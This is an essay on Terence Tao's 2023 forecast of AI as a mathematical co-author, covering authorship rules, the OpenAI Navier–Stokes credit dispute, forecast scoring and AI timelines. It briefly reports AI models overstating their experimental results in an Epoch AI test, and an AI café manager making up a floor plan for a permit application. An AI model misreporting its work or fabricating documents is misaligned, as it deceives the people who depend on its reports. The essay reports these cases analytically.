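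Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, wrote in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he routinely gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not take their agreement to mean that the argument is correct. This is sensible because models can share blind spots. If three models each miss an error 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same errors.

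Unaided AI is now useful for finding errors in papers, but a paper isn't necessarily correct just because AI finds none. Formalization can establish that a proof is correct, and Buzzard expects it to expose incomplete arguments in his own field and make refereeing "far less painful". Tao was already hopeful about this kind of error checking with a proof assistant in 2023.

### Who can be an author?

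Mathematicians have moved to rule out AI as a formal author. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". They published it on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. They recommended that authors disclose the tools they used and wrote that authors alone remain responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work. Tao called the declaration "an excellent starting point" in his August essay and quoted the passage on authorship.

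Tao could endorse this rule without giving up his forecast, because an AI can contribute to a paper without being its author. In Tao's Bernstein paper, ChatGPT proved a step that he could not, and he explained this on his blog while remaining the sole author. But if "co-author" means a name on the title page, the forecast fails under the rule Tao supports, no matter how capable the models become.

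Authorship is partly a social convention, so being listed as an author has never been a good test of ability. Since around 1990 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, but nobody concluded from this that it was a trustworthy collaborator. A group of mostly French mathematicians has published for decades under the name of a fictitious person, Nicolas Bourbaki. The first Polymath project, which Gowers started and Tao joined, published as D. H. J. Polymath.

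There is a reasonable case against a categorical rule barring AI authorship. If a model finds the idea and writes the proof while a person only types the question, giving the person all the credit is misleading. Mathematicians could instead record that the idea came from the model and have a named human take responsibility for it. The declaration's demand for disclosure already achieves much of this. There is also a good reason for it not to go further, because models often reproduce human ideas without citing them, and crediting the model could hide the contributions of the people it learned from.

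Neither scheme clearly covers companies. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper under its own name. The European Mathematical Society (2026) observed that the paper acknowledges both mathematicians and AI models, and that its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. When a company is the author, readers cannot tell which person will answer for the argument.

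### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The same paper started a dispute that no proof assistant can settle. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related equations. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account, in which he had put all his drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI when it had started work, and eventually learned that it was after information about his project had reached the company. OpenAI told him that its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked about training.

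According to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026), he also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, set its new model to work on all the open ones, and only later realized the rumor concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It then offered them a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its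 models, but calls this unlikely.

The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used private work, but the undisputed facts are troubling for anyone with an unfinished idea. OpenAI, which sells research tools, heard a rumor about two of its users' work and within days had some 10,000 agents on a closely related problem. OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop "sharing any promising research directions". People normally tell a co-author about their unpublished ideas, and Tao's 2023 conditions about proof verifiers and proper use did not cover that kind of trust.

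Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medalists, Tao among them, published a joint declaration, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Tao's signature is notable because Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the Leiden working group, had criticized him in June for publicly endorsing OpenAI. The medalists wrote that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned", because companies treat famous problems as benchmarks while mathematicians use them to gain understanding. They object to companies rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of the earlier work that made them possible. They do not claim that the models' mathematics is wrong, and they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields.

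## What does the forecast tell us about AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability, especially the ability to do most expert work. Hardly anyone seems to have used Tao's 2023 forecast as evidence about them, though it looks like good evidence because it has a date and a famous author, and on most readings it came true.

Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, recommended the essay on Twitter about two weeks after its date. Fan (2023) argued that mathematics would be the first science in which AI enabled major breakthroughs. He reasoned that mathematicians can write their work as code, theorem provers such as Lean can check it, and mathematics needs no physical experiments, unlike biology or medicine. Fan's summary of the forecast left out Tao's "say" and "when used properly", which made it firmer than the original.

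Fan's reasons count against generalizing quickly from mathematics to other fields. If AI masters mathematics early because mathematics needs no laboratory, then its success there is little evidence of when it will be good at laboratory work.

Tao has recalled that some readers found his forecast far too ambitious and others far too pessimistic. Reactions were warmer by 2026. AI Beat's March 2026 blog post *the 2026 prediction* praised the forecast as specific rather than "vague futurism", although Tao had named no test of success. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website called it one of the few AI predictions that "verified on schedule", but misquoted it as a prediction that AI would be "a colleague in mathematics". This record consists of only a tweet, a blog post and a reader's comment, none of which sets out a full argument about timelines.

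### From one forecast to shorter timelines

The argument that these remarks suggest would go roughly like this:

1. A leading expert made a dated forecast about AI.
2. AI met or exceeded it.
3. So forecasts of this kind are either informative or too cautious.
4. So AI that can do most expert work is nearer than people thought.

Tao's own verdict supports the second step, but he is an unusually skilled user. Epoch AI's *AI in math* looks more broadly at mathematics preprints. It reports that the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some authors probably use AI without saying so, but the figures still suggest that AI was doing something like a co-author's work on a small share of papers.

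If AI met Tao's forecast on schedule, as he said in February, people have a reason to trust his other dates, but if it far exceeded the forecast, as it had by the autumn, they have a reason to move those dates earlier. Either conclusion has to be applied to another forecast, and Tao's essay gave no date for AI that can do most expert work. The closest it came was the clause about "many other fields".

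### How much one success is worth

Suppose someone has no idea whether Tao is good at forecasting AI, and starts at even odds. Suppose also that a good forecaster's predictions come true 80% of the time and a poor forecaster's 40%. After one success, the chance that he is a good forecaster is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

That is a modest but real change. If the wording is so loose that people would have declared success in most possible futures, the two rates might be 90% and 80%. The chance is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, which is only slightly better than even.

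Tao's forecast probably lies between these cases. If progress had stopped in early 2025, a sympathetic reader could still have said that the models were trustworthy co-authors "when used properly". But many people in 2023 doubted that language models would ever be useful in research mathematics, and that view was wrong however it is interpreted.

People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. In a simple example, five experts each make one independent forecast, and the experts are either all good forecasters or all poor ones. At least one forecast will almost certainly come true if they are good, but the chance is still 92% if they are poor. Hearing only about a success therefore raises the chance that they are good from 50% to just 52%. Tao is famous enough that people might well have remembered a failure, so his success is slightly stronger evidence than the one in this example.

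*2025 in AI predictions* scores dated forecasts, which makes failures easy to find. One forecast was that AI would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score listed there is 37.2%. Another person wrongly predicted that within six months there would be a small model that learned continuously and was about as good as GPT-4.

Tao also made a less quoted forecast about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in November 2024, Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest problems, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a still harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported that by September 2026, less than two years after Tao's forecast, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier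 4 and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

If this counts as a miss, the chance that Tao is a good forecaster falls from 67% to 40%, using the same 80% and 40% success rates. Two forecasts are far too few to rate anyone, and the calculation mainly shows how much the rating depends on which forecasts people quote. The miss is still informative because Tao expected too little. This supports the other half of the third step, that experts have been too cautious, at least about mathematics.

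### Forecasts with clearer tests

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who commented on First Proof, backed his caution with a monetary bet against Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best models could write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*. The AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

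Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. In July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025), 16 months before the proof came.

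Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose his five-year bet. He conceded in August, less than 18 months after it began. *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper, and Litt said AI had not strictly met the terms but would very soon.

Even these terms were open to dispute. When traders in a prediction market on the bet asked whether one paper would be enough, Litt replied that the ability had to be repeatable, but that an autonomous AI proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should also count. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) credits the November proof to a model and a human mathematician together. If Litt had not already conceded, people could now be arguing about whether that proof was autonomous.

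Litt's explanation of his mistake matters more for timelines than the mistake itself. He told Be Giant that he had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. But their best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and their extensive knowledge often made up for the many human skills they still lacked. A great theorem is therefore much weaker evidence of broad ability in an AI than in a person.

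Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, dealt with both vagueness and selection by listing ten tasks in January 2026, estimating the probability that AI would do each by the end of the year, and scoring them all in August. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She scored this forecast as ambiguous because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she felt that AI had beaten it "in spirit".

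Something with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this result alone does not show that Cotra was too cautious. But together with Litt's bet and Tao's remark about FrontierMath, it forms a fairly consistent pattern of people who knew the subject well expecting AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did.

### "Many other fields as well"

Cotra's other tasks give a rough idea of whether the same was happening elsewhere. For each area she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing in 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. This is how they stood on 13 August:

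| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel: not done |
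| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Planning | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

AI progress was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and planning. Planned Obsolescence warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI. The gap between mathematics and the rest might have looked wider with messier tasks.

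In *Math 2.0* (2026), a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao explained the gap by listing three features that make mathematical problems suit machine learning. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and computers can check proofs. Producing and testing proofs takes no real-world data or experiments. There is also a huge, high-quality literature to train on. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of applications that lack one or more of these features. Tao called AI's results on open problems a "stark contrast" to its performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

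This undercuts the clause about "many other fields" in Tao's forecast. His rule of thumb, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, also undercuts it. He says the amount of AI that people can profitably use is roughly proportional to how strictly they check its work.

The clause was fairly accurate for software, where automatic tests provide some of the checking that a proof assistant provides in mathematics. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He reported Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. He also described GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, in which graders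 preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The graders were AI models, and human judges might be less impressed, but a year earlier AI graders had still preferred the human answers more than half the time.

AI has done less well at whole jobs. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin pointed out that most new cafés run by people fail too, so the loss alone proves little. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of messy files, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

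These tests used models from July or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. On this evidence, Tao was right about fields where people can specify a task clearly and check the result, but too early about other work.

### Mathematics as a warning sign

Some researchers think this caution misses the point. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that even skeptical computer scientists twenty years ago would have agreed that dangerous AI would come with warning signs: AI agents would break out of containment, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium Prize Problems. He wrote this a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He argued that because people had agreed in advance on what would alarm them, they should now be alarmed instead of looking for reasons why it doesn't count.

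This is a better argument than the one based on Tao's forecast, because the test is definite and nobody chose it after seeing the result. Aaronson is relying on memory for what his colleagues would have said, but he is surely right that a solved Millennium problem would have astonished them. The argument's weakness is that they would have chosen that sign probably because they assumed, like Litt, that a machine able to solve such problems could also do most other things.

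In a post that Zvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, rejects the objection that AI merely solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He thinks the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI, but he does not claim that they will work for everything.

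If he is right about that last point, cafés and weddings hardly matter, because AI could improve itself first and learn the rest afterwards. A commenter on the Litt–Besiroglu market made a similar argument. *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the commenter thought would be worth more than a year of human mathematics. A company with that ability would surely spend far more on AI research, and might make several years of progress in one year.

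Judging by what OpenAI spent on its ten summer solutions, the mathematics was much cheaper than the commenter assumed. Success in AI research has not followed as easily. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

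These tests are small and some of the models are already out of date, but the results are still evidence against treating AI research as a kind of mathematics. Lean can check a proof definitively with little time or computing power. Testing a new training method takes more of both, and a good result in a small experiment may not hold in a large one.

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see independently of the AI companies how fast the technology is moving. Tao supports the letter, though his work with the industry made him ineligible to sign it. His support is compatible with his lecture three weeks later, because a very uneven AI can still be improving alarmingly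 fast.

People who forecast AI for a living have given mathematics less weight. Wiblin listed seven pieces of evidence from the first half of 2026 and called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture ambiguous. He assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics, and watches messy real-world tasks instead. His timeline shortened by about a year, mostly because of useful AI agents, fast-growing revenue and signs that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He said he would think differently if models began to have sudden insights they hadn't been trained to have. He also thinks it is unknown how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else.

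Wiblin recorded this on 3 July, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and might be more impressed now. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, after the first of those proofs. The update reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development considerably. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, which is far more direct evidence than any theorem.
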